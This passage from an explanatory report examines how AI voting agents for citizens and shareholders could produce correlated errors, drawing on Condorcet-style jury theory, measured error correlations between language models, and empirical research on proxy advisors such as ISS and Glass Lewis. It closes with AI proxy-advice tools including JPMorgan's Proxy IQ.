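The 98% figure also flatters human voters, who read the same newspapers and talk to each other. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, describe each voter's judgement as a mixture of a shared component and a private one. If ρ is the weight of the shared component, the accuracy of the majority approaches

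$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the group grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 60% and ρ at only 0.1, even an enormous electorate is right just 79% of the time. Handing every vote to the 75% model would then cost four percentage points instead of 23. The damage from a shared model therefore depends heavily on how independent its users were to begin with.

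### How often different models make the same mistake

If voters use agents from different companies, the agents' errors might be independent enough for the theorem to apply. Researchers have tested this in several ways, with mostly discouraging results.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

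One way to express this is as an effective number of independent voters. If the average correlation between the errors of n voters is r, that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

which can never exceed 1/r, however many voters there are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model, while independent errors would have given about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. By Kohli's estimate, ten human judges were worth four to six independent votes on this and two similar tasks.

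Other tests give similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for daily calls on 24 large American stocks and found an error correlation of 0.96. This test is the closest to a shareholder's decision, but also the least typical. When all three models gave a call, they all said "buy" at least 95% of the time, so they were bound to be right and wrong together.

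Mixing models sometimes improves a group's judgement. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), a majority vote across several models and personas scored 75.8% at judging which stories were alike, compared with 67.7% for the best individual voter.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim that models agree "too much" needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree, since many of them would get hard questions wrong anyway. That baseline matters for explaining the agreement, but it matters less to an electorate, which gets the wrong result whether its agents share a training flaw or all find the question hard.

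Most of these studies used models well behind the best of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and a model that was right 99% of the time would beat even the 101 independent voters. But nobody has measured how accurate models are on typical ballot questions, many of which require a prediction about a policy or a company.

### Choosing among vendors

Adding more copies of one model improves a group's judgement very little. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* that ten copies of a small model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that accuracy stayed flat between five copies and 40. Mixing model families raised the equivalent number of independent forecasters to about 2.2. They traced much of the correlation between the models' answers to preference optimization, the stage of training that teaches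 a model which answers people prefer. The test questions were about common misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the correlation.

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In Kohli's test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and Hai, using a measure that gives higher figures, found correlations of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. Their formula implies that if agents that are each right 75% of the time were correlated to that degree, even an unlimited number of them together would be right only about 81% of the time.

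An organisation that wants its members' agents to make different mistakes should test them on past decisions whose results it knows, and compare which decisions each agent got wrong. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned how to combine models' forecasts gave more weight to models with unusual errors, and a model's accuracy had almost no effect on its weight.

It is sensible for each voter to choose the most accurate agent rather than an unusual one, but if everyone does this, they all end up with the same errors.

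### When advice replaces research

The finance economists Andrey Malenko and Nadya Malenko studied this conflict before voting agents existed, using the case of proxy advisors, whose recommendations have a large effect on shareholder votes. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) models a shareholder vote on a proposal that will either raise or lower the company's value. All the shareholders want the value to rise. Each can pay to do their own research, buy the advisor's recommendation, do both or neither. Both sources can be wrong, but shareholders who do their own research make independent mistakes, while everyone who buys the recommendation makes the same one.

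A shareholder's vote matters only when the others are evenly split. In a 2016 working paper with the same title, Malenko and Malenko consider a shareholder who can get either source for the same price, when the others are uninformed or already follow the advisor. An even split reveals nothing about whether the advice is good, so the shareholder buys whichever source is more accurate, even if the difference is tiny. Suppose research is right 60% of the time and the advice 61%. The advice is the better purchase for one person, but if all 101 shareholders followed it, the group's accuracy would drop from 98% to 61%. (In the full model some shareholders don't buy, because nobody would pay for information if the other votes were certain to be unanimous.)

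The main result is that the advisor improves decisions only if its recommendations are accurate enough. Otherwise, even an unbiased advisor that charges a very small fee draws shareholders away from research that would have helped everyone.

The advisor's pricing makes both problems worse. If its information is poor, it sets a low fee to attract shareholders, who then do less research of their own. If its information is very good, it earns the most by charging more and selling to fewer shareholders, so too few use it. Forcing fees down would therefore help if the advisor is good but hurt if it is bad. An AI agent that costs almost nothing is like an advisor with a very low fee. Nearly everyone would use a good one, but a mediocre one would lead people to do much less research themselves.

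When voters would not have done their own research, advice has none to displace, and even an imprecise advisor is useful, according to the working paper. If the 101 shareholders would otherwise have guessed, the group would have been right half the time, so following a model that is right 75% of the time would be a large improvement. This probably describes most small investors and most voters in a race for county surveyor, but it fits a pension fund with its own research team much less well.

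### Delegating to people who know more

Liquid democracy lets people pass their votes to those who know more. *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective*, by Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia, studies a vote with one correct answer and assumes that people delegate only to better-informed acquaintances. It proves that, even under this assumption, no procedure in which voters look only at their own acquaintances can be guaranteed to do at least as well as direct voting in every case and better in some.

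The reason is the same as with the shared model. If 100 voters know the same expert, they can all delegate to that person, who is right 75% of the time, and lose the benefit of having 101 opinions. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia showed that a central procedure can provide the guarantee, under mild assumptions, by limiting how many votes one delegate may hold. If 105 voters give their votes to 21 independent experts, each right 75% of the time and each holding five votes, the group is right about 99% of the time. A similar limit on how many votes one AI provider may cast would help only if different providers made different mistakes.

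*Direct voting and proxy voting* (Green-Armytage, 2014) is more optimistic about optional delegation. In its model, voters have different values, and each has a true position on every issue but may vote for something else because they don't understand the details. They may also misjudge what a potential proxy believes. Voters delegate only when the proxy's vote is likely to be closer to their true position than their own vote would be. The option to delegate therefore makes individual votes more accurate and tends to move the median vote closer to where it would be if everyone were fully informed.

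This assumes that people know how well informed they and their proxies are. Someone who overestimates a chatbot's understanding of local taxes may delegate when they shouldn't. Shared errors are also a problem, because if everyone's agent votes for a tax rate two points too high, the median will be two points too high.

A proxy can also agree with a voter on every proposal the voter knows about and still vote badly on the others. *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting* (Amanatidis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2024) was motivated by organisations such as Project Catalyst, a blockchain funding programme that can receive more than a thousand proposals per round. In the paper's model, voters have opinions on only a few proposals. Proxies publish complete approval ballots, and voters delegate to a proxy who agrees with them on enough of the proposals they know about. The proposal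 with the most approvals wins.

In one example, three voters would all approve the first of four proposals if they knew about it. Two of them delegate to a proxy who approves everything. The third votes directly for the second proposal, which then wins with three votes, even though the two who delegated would reject it if they studied it.

The results depend on how much voters must agree with a proxy's ballot before they delegate to it. Suppose a proxy knows all the voters' true preferences and wants only the best outcome. If voters require more than 50% agreement, this proxy alone may be unable to prevent the election of a proposal that only two people support, even when another would have everyone's approval. If voters require just 50%, two such proxies can always elect the best proposal if one approves everything and the other approves only the best proposal. Whatever a voter thinks of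 the proposals they know, they will agree with one of these ballots at least half the time.

A pair of dishonest proxies could often use the same method to elect some other proposal that few voters had heard of. A voting agent that agrees with its voter on familiar issues has similar freedom to steer votes on obscure ones.

### Whether personal instructions restore diversity

For questions of taste, these worries don't apply if personal agents represent their voters accurately, because the agents have different instructions. A pacifist's agent and a general's agent should vote differently on the defence budget even if both run on the same model.

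Share voting offers some support for customizing advice. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026), in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, found that 80% of funds receive customized recommendations from a major proxy advisor, and that these differ substantially from its standard ones. Customization also addresses a problem that *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) models. In the model, competing advisors tailor their advice to the average investor. When investors differ in how much they care about social goals, this can produce results that fully informed investors would not have chosen.

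When agents share one model, their users' different values don't correct the model's factual mistakes. Suppose one investor wants the highest return and another cares mostly about pollution. If the model wrongly believes that a new factory will be both profitable and clean, both investors' agents will vote for it.

In tests, giving models different roles made their errors somewhat less correlated, but not nearly enough. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model roles such as sceptic and domain expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, the correlation was 19% lower for the more distinctive personas than for the others, but still 0.39. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.67 to 0.93 between an advocate and a domain expert across six sets of questions. A sceptic's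 errors were more distinctive, with a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 with the advocate's on two of the sets, so telling a model to doubt the evidence may reduce correlation more than giving it a different profession.

It is also easy to give agents varied opinions without getting the usual benefits of variety. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gave agents value profiles based on human survey answers. The agents started with more varied opinions than real people, but discussion did not improve their reasoning on a measure that had improved for humans.

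Personal instructions would restore the jury theorem's benefit only if voters gave their agents information as well as values. For example, a nurse might know that the local hospital can't staff a new ward, and a former employee might know why a company's last merger failed. Agents would also have to act on this information even when the model disagreed. In the 101-voter example, about 90 agents would have to vote on their own voter's judgement to get the group back to 94%.

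An agent that serves its voter well has little reason to give weight to the voter's own opinion. If the voter is right 60% of the time and the model 75%, the agent gives the voter a more accurate ballot by ignoring that opinion. A committee could keep its members' own judgements by having members write them down before their agents report, and counting them separately, but members would then have to do some of the thinking they had hoped to delegate.

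## What proxy advisors show about voters who follow the same advice

American mutual funds, pension funds and other institutions have bought voting advice from the same few firms since the 1980s. Mutual funds have had to publish their votes since 2003, so researchers can study how closely the funds follow the advice and how the companies they hold shares in react.

### Why investors buy advice

A fund that holds shares in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one ballot. Suppose it owns 0.1% of a company worth $1 billion, the right decision on a proposal would raise the company's value by 1%, and the fund's vote has a one in 100 chance of deciding the outcome. The company would gain $10 million and the fund's share would be $10,000, so its vote is worth $100 on average. That doesn't pay for much research, but a firm that sells the same research to a thousand funds can spend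 far more.

Small investors in this position usually don't vote, but institutions have had less choice. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) traces the demand for advice to a 1974 law that made pension managers responsible for voting in their members' interest, and to a 2003 SEC rule that required investment advisers to adopt written voting policies. The SEC also took the view that a fund avoided conflicts of interest if it followed an independent firm's policy. *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2013) points out that buying recommendations can therefore be the cheapest way for a fund to meet its legal duty, whether or not the recommendations are good.

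Two firms dominate proxy advice. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), founded in 1985, has over 3,000 clients, and Glass Lewis, founded in 2003, has about 1,300. Shu, in *The proxy advisory industry*, used the formatting of mutual funds' official filings to identify each fund's advisor. In 2021 ISS had 48% of the assets under advice and Glass Lewis had 42%. Many studies cite a combined share of 97%, which ISS disputes.

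### From a policy to a submitted ballot

Each advisor has traditionally applied a standard set of guidelines, called its benchmark policy, to every company. A client can follow the benchmark, choose a ready-made alternative such as a Catholic or environmental policy, or pay for a custom one. For a custom policy, the advisor's analysts turn the client's guidelines into rules that software applies, as Glass Lewis' *Custom Policy for Proxy Voting* describes. For example, a fund might oppose directors who sit on too many boards unless the company's board oversees environmental risks well.

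Hu and colleagues describe how funds vote through Glass Lewis, using data on 25,046 funds and more than 31,000 meetings between 2011 and 2017. The advisor's voting platform fills in each ballot according to the fund's policy. If the fund does nothing, the platform submits the ballot on a date the fund has chosen, usually four days before the meeting. Until then, the fund can change any vote. On average, funds submitted only 36% of their ballots by hand, so most votes went out under what amounts to a standing instruction.

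### How many votes a recommendation moves

Support for a proposal usually drops when ISS opposes it. But ISS tends to oppose bad proposals, which would lose votes anyway, so the drop alone doesn't show that ISS influences voters.

Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, found a way to separate the two in "say on pay" votes, in which shareholders cast a non-binding vote on executives' pay. In 2010 and 2011, ISS first compared each company's one- and three-year shareholder returns with its industry's median. If both were below the median, ISS examined the company's pay plan in depth. Companies just below this cutoff therefore got much more scrutiny than those just above it, although they were otherwise much alike.

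ISS opposed about 10% of the pay plans just above the cutoff and 25% of those just below. If support for the plans also drops at the cutoff, the extra negative recommendations are the likely cause. To find the effect of one recommendation, Malenko and Shen in essence divide the change in support by the change in the share of negative recommendations. Their estimate is that a negative recommendation reduces support by 25 percentage points, which corresponds to a drop of about 3.75 points in average support at the cutoff:

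$$\frac{-3.75 \text{ points}}{0.25 - 0.10} = -25 \text{ points}$$

The average drops by so little because only about 15 in every 100 companies get a different recommendation for being on the wrong side.

Several checks support this explanation. In 2012, after ISS had stopped using the rule, shareholder support no longer changed at the cutoff. It also didn't change there in votes on directors, to which the rule had never applied. Companies would have struggled to control which side of the cutoff they fell on, because the cutoff depended on the share prices of other companies in their industry.

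Strictly, the result applies only to companies near the cutoff in those two years. It also doesn't mean a quarter of shareholders obey ISS without thinking, since some may have read its report and found it convincing. But the effect was larger at companies whose institutional investors held small stakes or traded often, and those investors have the least reason to do their own research.

Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, had reached a much lower figure for elections in which directors ran unopposed. They concluded that an ISS recommendation shifts 6% to 10% of votes, while commentators at the time were claiming from 14% to more than a third.

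The difference probably has more to do with method than with the type of vote. According to Malenko and Shen, a study of director elections by Bach and Metzger also put the effect at 25%. Choi and colleagues compared votes with and without a negative recommendation, adjusting for facts about the company and the director that investors care about. If investors learned some of those facts from ISS, this adjustment removes part of the influence being measured. Choi and colleagues conclude that much of ISS's influence comes from collecting information that its clients consider important. The lower figure is therefore closer to the effect of the recommendation alone, and the higher one is closer to the combined effect of the recommendation and the research behind it.

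Shu's more recent estimates compare an advisor's clients with other investors voting on the same proposal. When ISS opposes a director, its clients are 20 percentage points more likely than non-clients to vote against that director. For Glass Lewis, the difference is 13 points. If ISS's clients cast 48% of the votes, a 20-point change among them moves the total by a little under 10 points, which is close to the top of Choi and colleagues' range. That figure could be too high, because investors may choose an advisor they already agree with, or too low, because ISS may also influence non-clients.

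The voting platform itself seems to affect how funds vote. Among funds that subscribe to both ISS and Glass Lewis, those that vote through ISS's platform agree with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those that vote through Glass Lewis's platform agree with Glass Lewis 19 percentage points more often. Funds may choose the platform of the advisor they trust more, but it is also easy to leave a pre-filled ballot unchanged.

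The largest contrast is between institutions and individuals. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2021) covers nearly all American shareholder meetings from 2015 to 2017. Lux and colleagues report its result as follows: when ISS opposes management, institutions' support for management falls by 50.7 percentage points, but retail investors' support falls by only 1.8. They treat retail investors as a control group, reasoning that if ISS were just good at spotting bad proposals, individuals would turn against the same ones.

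That reasoning is weakened by the fact that institutions and individuals want different things. Brav and colleagues found that institutions support shareholder proposals about corporate governance far more strongly than individuals do. ISS also consults institutions when it writes its guidelines, so some of the 50.7 points must reflect agreement rather than influence. Access to information doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since wealthy individuals, who could afford better research, responded no more strongly than small shareholders.

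None of these studies establishes how large the effect is today. A new study would be difficult because, according to Larcker and Tayan's *Seven Questions About Proxy Advisors* (2024), ISS's recommendations are no longer in the databases researchers relied on.

The exact size of proxy advisors' influence makes no difference to the outcome of most pay votes. The average pay plan won about 90% of votes in 2011, so it would still have a comfortable majority after losing 25 points. Votes on shareholder proposals are often closer. According to Lux and colleagues, nearly a quarter in recent years were decided by a margin of 10% or less. Moving 6% of the votes from one side to the other changes the margin by 12 points, so even the lowest estimate of the advisors' influence is enough to reverse some results.

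### Funds that vote automatically

Critics call it robo-voting when an investor follows a proxy advisor on nearly every vote. Lux and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Paul Rose that counted 114 institutions, with $5 trillion in assets, that agreed with ISS or Glass Lewis at least 99.5% of the time in 2020. High agreement is normal because about 95% of ballot items are routine, but reaching 99.5% also requires agreeing with the advisor on at least nine-tenths of the disputed items, so these institutions were following the advice. According to Larcker and Tayan's summary, Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found in 2015 that about 25% of institutional investors voted "indiscriminately" with ISS. Shu finds that the practice is growing, especially among smaller investors and index funds.

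The largest asset managers are more independent of proxy advisors. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies, and they have their own research teams. In 2016 and 2017, ISS supported over 70% of shareholder proposals, while four of the largest managers supported between 14% and 33%.

Hu and colleagues compared ballots that the platform submitted automatically with Glass Lewis's benchmark recommendations. They show that a fund that departs from the benchmark may simply have a custom policy, although researchers have often assumed that such a fund makes its own voting decisions.

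| Automatically submitted ballots | Match for funds without a custom policy | Match for funds with one |
|---|---|---|
| All meetings | 95.4% | 74.5% |
| Meetings with an environmental or social proposal | about 95% | 58.6% |
| Meetings with a governance proposal | about 95% | 62.6% |

A ballot counts as a match only if every vote on it agrees with the benchmark. With nine items on a typical ballot, a quarter of ballots could differ from the benchmark even if about 97% of individual votes agreed. So custom policies probably leave most votes unchanged, but the differences are concentrated in meetings with proposals that investors argue about.

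Custom policies also seem to affect which meetings funds pay attention to. Funds can ask the platform to alert them to certain proposals. Compared with other funds that vote by hand equally often, funds with custom policies do more of that voting at contentious meetings. These funds may have been more careful investors to begin with, so the policy isn't necessarily the reason. Funds that pick a ready-made policy show no sign of this extra care. They tend to have strong views and own shares in a very large number of companies, and they rarely vote by hand on more than 5% to 7% of ballots, even at contentious meetings.

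In 2019 regulators considered banning pre-filled ballots and automatic submission, to make investors do more research. Hu and colleagues argue that a ban could lead them to do less. Funds forced to fill in every routine ballot would have less time for the difficult ones, and some might give up their custom policies and follow the benchmark.

### Pay plans written for the advisor

Companies noticed early that they could win votes by satisfying ISS. In a 2012 survey that Larcker and colleagues cite, over 70% of directors and executives said proxy advisors had influenced their pay programmes. In March 2011 Disney asked shareholders to ignore a negative ISS recommendation on its pay plan. About two weeks later it removed the main feature ISS had objected to, and ISS changed its recommendation the same day.

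Larcker and colleagues tested whether such changes were good for shareholders by looking at companies that changed executive pay before their first compulsory say-on-pay vote in 2011. On the day a company disclosed the change, its share return was on average 0.44% lower if the change followed the advisors' known preferences than if it was unrelated to them. They conclude that boards were giving up some value to avoid a bad recommendation. But investors may also take a sudden change in pay as a sign that the board expects trouble at the meeting, and that could lower the share price whatever the quality of the new plan.

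Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch, in *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors*, studied changes companies made after the vote and found no clear market reaction. Even changes large enough to win ISS's support the following year did not move the share price. This contradicts the idea that advisors force companies into harmful pay plans, but it doesn't show that the advice improves those plans.

They also found that companies respond to ISS's rules as well as to their shareholders. Of 269 companies whose pay plans ISS had opposed in 2011, 55% reported changing the plan because of the vote. That share jumped from 32% to 72% once votes against the plan reached 30%. This threshold has no legal significance, because the vote is not binding, but ISS had announced that it would oppose companies that ignored dissent above 30%.

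Ertimur and colleagues examined the advisors' reports on 1,275 companies and found little sign that the advisors apply one formula to every company, a common criticism. Companies with the same controversial feature in their pay plans often got different ratings, depending on their circumstances. The two advisors also often disagreed. Of the plans that at least one opposed, both opposed only 17.9%.

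Later studies reviewed by Larcker and Tayan don't agree either. Two found that executive pay has become more alike across companies, partly because of the advisors, and linked this to lower shareholder value. Another found that companies with low support on pay had good returns afterwards if they talked to ISS about it. In a survey, 53% of companies said that, to avoid a negative recommendation, they paid their chief executive less than they otherwise would have. Many shareholders would consider the lower pay a success.

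### Mistakes, judgement calls and consulting fees

Voters who follow the same advice also share its mistakes, but it's hard to say how many mistakes proxy advisors make. A free-market think tank counted 107 filings between 2016 and 2018 in which companies complained about recommendations, including 39 alleged factual errors. The Council of Institutional Investors replied that most such "errors" are disagreements over method.

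Some disputes have no right answer. In 2024 AtriCure, a medical device company, asked shareholders to protect its officers from certain lawsuits, as Delaware law had recently begun to allow. ISS supported the plan, while Glass Lewis opposed it because it wants officers held to the highest standard of conduct. Most funds in Hu and colleagues' data had custom policies, so Lux and colleagues overstate the problem when they object that Glass Lewis imposed one philosophy on all its clients. Their objection does apply to clients who followed the benchmark policy because a custom one cost too much.

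ISS also has a conflict of interest, because it sells consulting to the companies it judges. Glass Lewis doesn't. Lux and colleagues describe a study by Tao Li of what happened when Glass Lewis started covering companies that ISS already covered. ISS became tougher on its likely consulting clients, relative to other companies. This suggests that ISS had been too lenient with its clients, and that leniency became riskier once investors could compare two opinions. The evidence is indirect because ISS's client list is confidential. Li treated the 1,000 largest companies as likely clients, and large companies may differ in other ways.

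### Regulators and the end of the single recommendation

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump criticized proxy advisors' support for diversity and environmental policies and directed the SEC's chairman to review the rules on these firms. The SEC had imposed new restrictions on them in 2020 and reversed most of those in 2022, and federal appeals courts then issued conflicting rulings on both decisions.

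Texas passed a law in 2025 aimed partly at custom advice. As Hu and colleagues describe it, an advisor that gives "materially different" recommendations to different clients would have to notify those clients, the company and the state's attorney general. This would discourage the customization that critics of the benchmark policies want. If such a law covered personal voting agents, providers might have to send notices about nearly every contested vote, because their users would want different things.

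The federal government has also turned to antitrust law and subpoenas. In 2026 the Justice Department cited "significant competition concerns" and withdrew a 1987 letter telling ISS that it did not plan to take action against the firm, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. The SEC has demanded millions of lines of data on how ISS's clients voted. ISS (2026) argued in court in September that the demand is unconstitutional, but the judge seemed reluctant to block it, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*. A company that ran voting agents for the public would hold similar records about private citizens.

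Proxy advisors are moving away from giving every client the same advice. Starting with the 2027 season, Glass Lewis will stop issuing benchmark recommendations and offer only customized ones. ISS applied about 480 custom policies in 2025, and clients with such policies accounted for 86% of the shares it processed in 2022. Some large clients are leaving the advisors, including JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, which are switching to their own AI systems.

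If advisors give each client a different recommendation, outsiders will find it harder to measure the advisors' influence. Malenko and Shen could compare the votes on each pay plan with the single recommendation ISS gave. With hundreds of private policies, an error in the shared underlying research could change many votes, and no one could look up the advice that caused the change.

### How far the comparison with personal agents goes

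People will probably rely on personal agents as funds rely on proxy advisors. Funds follow advisors most closely when they have small stakes and little time, and most citizens and small shareholders have even less reason to research a ballot. The platform results also suggest that people will accept more of an agent's choices if the ballot arrives filled in than if they have to copy the choices themselves.

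Concentration could be worse with agents, even if more companies compete, because several AI providers could offer less variety than ISS and Glass Lewis did. The correlation between the two firms' recommendations on pay was only about 0.2, calculated from Ertimur and colleagues' counts. Tests of AI models from different companies have found correlations of about 0.4 or more between their errors. Comparing recommendations with errors is rough, but ISS and Glass Lewis at least used visibly different methods.

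Boards and campaigns would also adapt to voting agents. Boards had to work out from ISS's published guidelines what it would accept. With voting agents, a board or a campaign writing a ballot measure could test dozens of drafts on the most popular agents and publish the one those agents most often voted for.

Personal instructions are the clearest advantage agents have over proxy advisors. Custom policies are most common among institutions with large holdings, because setting them up takes money and staff time. An agent could give a small shareholder something similar after a short conversation. That would solve the problem in the AtriCure case, where shareholders simply had different views about lawsuits. But voters who don't want the conversation may choose a ready-made policy, and the funds that chose one hardly ever looked at their ballots again.

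Because agents cost little, they would also bring in people whom proxy advisors never reached. In the earlier example of a company with 100 shares, retail investors hold 40. At the usual turnout, they cast 12 of about 58 votes, and those votes depend least on ISS. If agents voted all 40 retail shares and institutions voted as before, the agents would cast 46% of the votes. Turnout would be much higher, but if most of the agents used one model, the company would lose its most independent group of voters.

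Funds use proxy advisors partly because they have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their clients' interest, and following outside advice lets them show that they had a reason for their vote. Citizens owe no such duty when they vote for themselves, and they can leave a contest blank, so they may rely on agents less than funds rely on ISS. But funds have professional staff who sometimes notice bad advice and vote against it. Shu finds that ISS and Glass Lewis are more likely to change a recommendation after many investors have disagreed with it. An agent's provider wouldn't get this feedback from voters who approve every ballot without reading it.

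## AI systems that advise shareholders, and how they can be swayed

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business told clients that it would stop using outside proxy advisors for votes at American companies. An in-house AI tool called Proxy IQ would help its staff decide instead. Most investors can't build such a tool, but they can ask a chatbot for advice. Researchers have started to test how good that advice is and how easily a proposal's author can change it.

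### Proxy IQ

Proxy IQ analyses JPMorgan's own data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to Banking Dive. JPMorgan claimed in a memo to clients that no other big investment firm had managed to "fully eliminate any reliance on external proxy advisors" when voting in America.

JPMorgan had already planned to remove outside recommendations from its voting systems by the end of 2024, so the break was less sudden than it sounds. If it carried out that plan, Proxy IQ mostly replaced outside data and research.

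Proxy IQ covers less than the $7 trillion in client assets that Free Systems says it votes. That total is for all of JPMorgan's asset and wealth management, including bonds and cash, which carry no votes at annual meetings. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, gives a similar figure for what the business manages. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) puts its equity portfolios at about $1.3 trillion, and Proxy IQ covers only American companies.

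People still make the decisions, at least formally. Particle News describes the tool as analysing meetings for portfolio managers. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) fix some votes in advance, although staff can override them if they give reasons. The guidelines leave other items, including executive pay and environmental proposals, for staff to decide case by case. An employee called the proxy administrator either settles these based on past practice or sends them to the portfolio managers, who can each vote their own clients' shares differently. For American companies, the managers are allowed to read only JPMorgan's own research.

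A tool that only advises can still determine most votes if managers rarely disagree with it. Similarly, funds that vote through Glass Lewis's platform can change any vote, but they leave most of their pre-filled ballots unchanged.

JPMorgan also still has outside firms cast some votes. It hands all voting for one group of index strategies to an independent voting service. It may do the same for shares that only its index-tracking portfolios hold, and for votes where it has a conflict of interest, such as those on its own stock. The memo's claim is therefore more accurate for the votes JPMorgan decides itself than for all the votes its clients have entrusted to it.

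There doesn't yet seem to be a public tally of how JPMorgan voted in 2026. In 2025, before it switched to Proxy IQ, it voted on 100,672 proposals worldwide and opposed management about 10.5% of the time. Comparing the two years wouldn't show much about Proxy IQ's effect, because the proposals also changed. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026 while the number submitted fell. A better test would compare JPMorgan's American votes with those of similar managers on the same proposals, before and after the switch.

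### Responsibility for the votes

American regulators have welcomed AI advice but expect people to check it. In a January speech reprinted by CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), Brian Daly of the SEC imagined an AI agent that could read hundreds of company voting documents, compare them with a manager's values and recommend votes "pretty much, for free". He added that people need to review the output, and that AI should enhance human judgement without replacing it.

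On 3 December Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, told a meeting of New York lawyers that investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's money, remain responsible for their votes even when they use proxy advisors. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that he also urged them to rely less on any single source of advice. Atkins was talking about proxy advisors such as ISS, but the duty seems no lighter when the advice comes from software. The SEC's December guidance calls on advisers with voting authority to investigate enough to avoid basing votes on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. That should include false claims used in an AI tool's advice.

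Managers who all follow one AI system may face another legal problem, because regulators could ask whether they count as a group. Under American law, a group must disclose its combined holdings once they exceed 5% of a company. Daly mentioned the same concern about investors who habitually follow one proxy advisor.

### A language model with ISS's guidelines

One simple way to build an AI proxy advisor is to give a language model an existing advisor's rules. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) did this with Meta's Llama, using shareholder proposals and ISS guidelines from 2009 to 2021. They gave the model each proposal's text, the sponsor's supporting statement and the board's opposing statement, and required it to answer "for" or "against". Its answers matched ISS's recommendations 71.7% of the time. Adding ISS's published guideline for that type of proposal raised agreement to 75%.

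Neither figure is very impressive. ISS supported over 70% of shareholder proposals in 2016 and 2017, so a program that always answered "for" would have agreed with ISS about as often in those years.

The guidelines may have helped so little because they leave many decisions to judgment. By 2021 nearly 45% of ISS's guidelines on shareholder proposals called for a case-by-case decision, compared with less than 15% in earlier years, and agreement was lowest on the proposals these covered. Some of the other disagreements arose because ISS occasionally seemed to oppose proposals that its own guidelines supported without exception.

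The model's advice still contained some information that ISS's didn't. After adjusting for the recommendations of ISS and management, Lee and Souther found that proposals the model favoured got more votes, including from mutual funds that often depart from ISS. When the model supported an environmental or social proposal, the company tended to have more environmental or social incidents the following year. ISS's recommendations did not predict these incidents. But Meta trained Llama after 2021, so its training data may have covered some of these votes and incidents, which an adviser working at the time could not have read about in advance.

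Lee and Souther also used the model to look for bias in ISS's advice by counting cases in which ISS opposed a proposal that the model, following ISS's rules, would have supported. These cases were more common at companies that disclosed hiring a governance consultant. The pattern looks suspicious because ISS sells such consulting, but companies usually don't name the consultant, and a company that hires one is probably lobbying in other ways too. Lee and Souther don't claim to have identified the cause. Clients could still use the method to find recommendations that an advisor ought to explain, even if they don't trust the model's own votes.

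### A model trained on share prices

Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, built a system to find the vote that raises a company's value, whatever ISS thinks of it. It isn't a chatbot. It combines three statistical models, which use data about the company and the proposal to predict how the share price will react to the vote. The system makes one prediction for the proposal passing and another for it failing:

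$$\text{advice} = \begin{cases} \text{for} & \text{if } \hat{r}_{\text{pass}} > \hat{r}_{\text{fail}} \\ \text{against} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here r̂ is the predicted abnormal return, the part of the shares' return over the three days around the vote that wider market movements would not explain. If the system predicts a rise of 0.4% when a proposal passes and a fall of 0.3% when it fails, it advises voting for the proposal.

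The researchers used only close votes, because when everyone expects a pay plan to win 90% support, the share price already reflects that result and hardly moves on the day of the vote. They developed the system on votes from 2007 to 2019 and tested it on votes from 2020 to 2024. When the result of a vote matched the system's advice, the abnormal return was about one percentage point higher than when it didn't, or $10 million for a company worth $1 billion.

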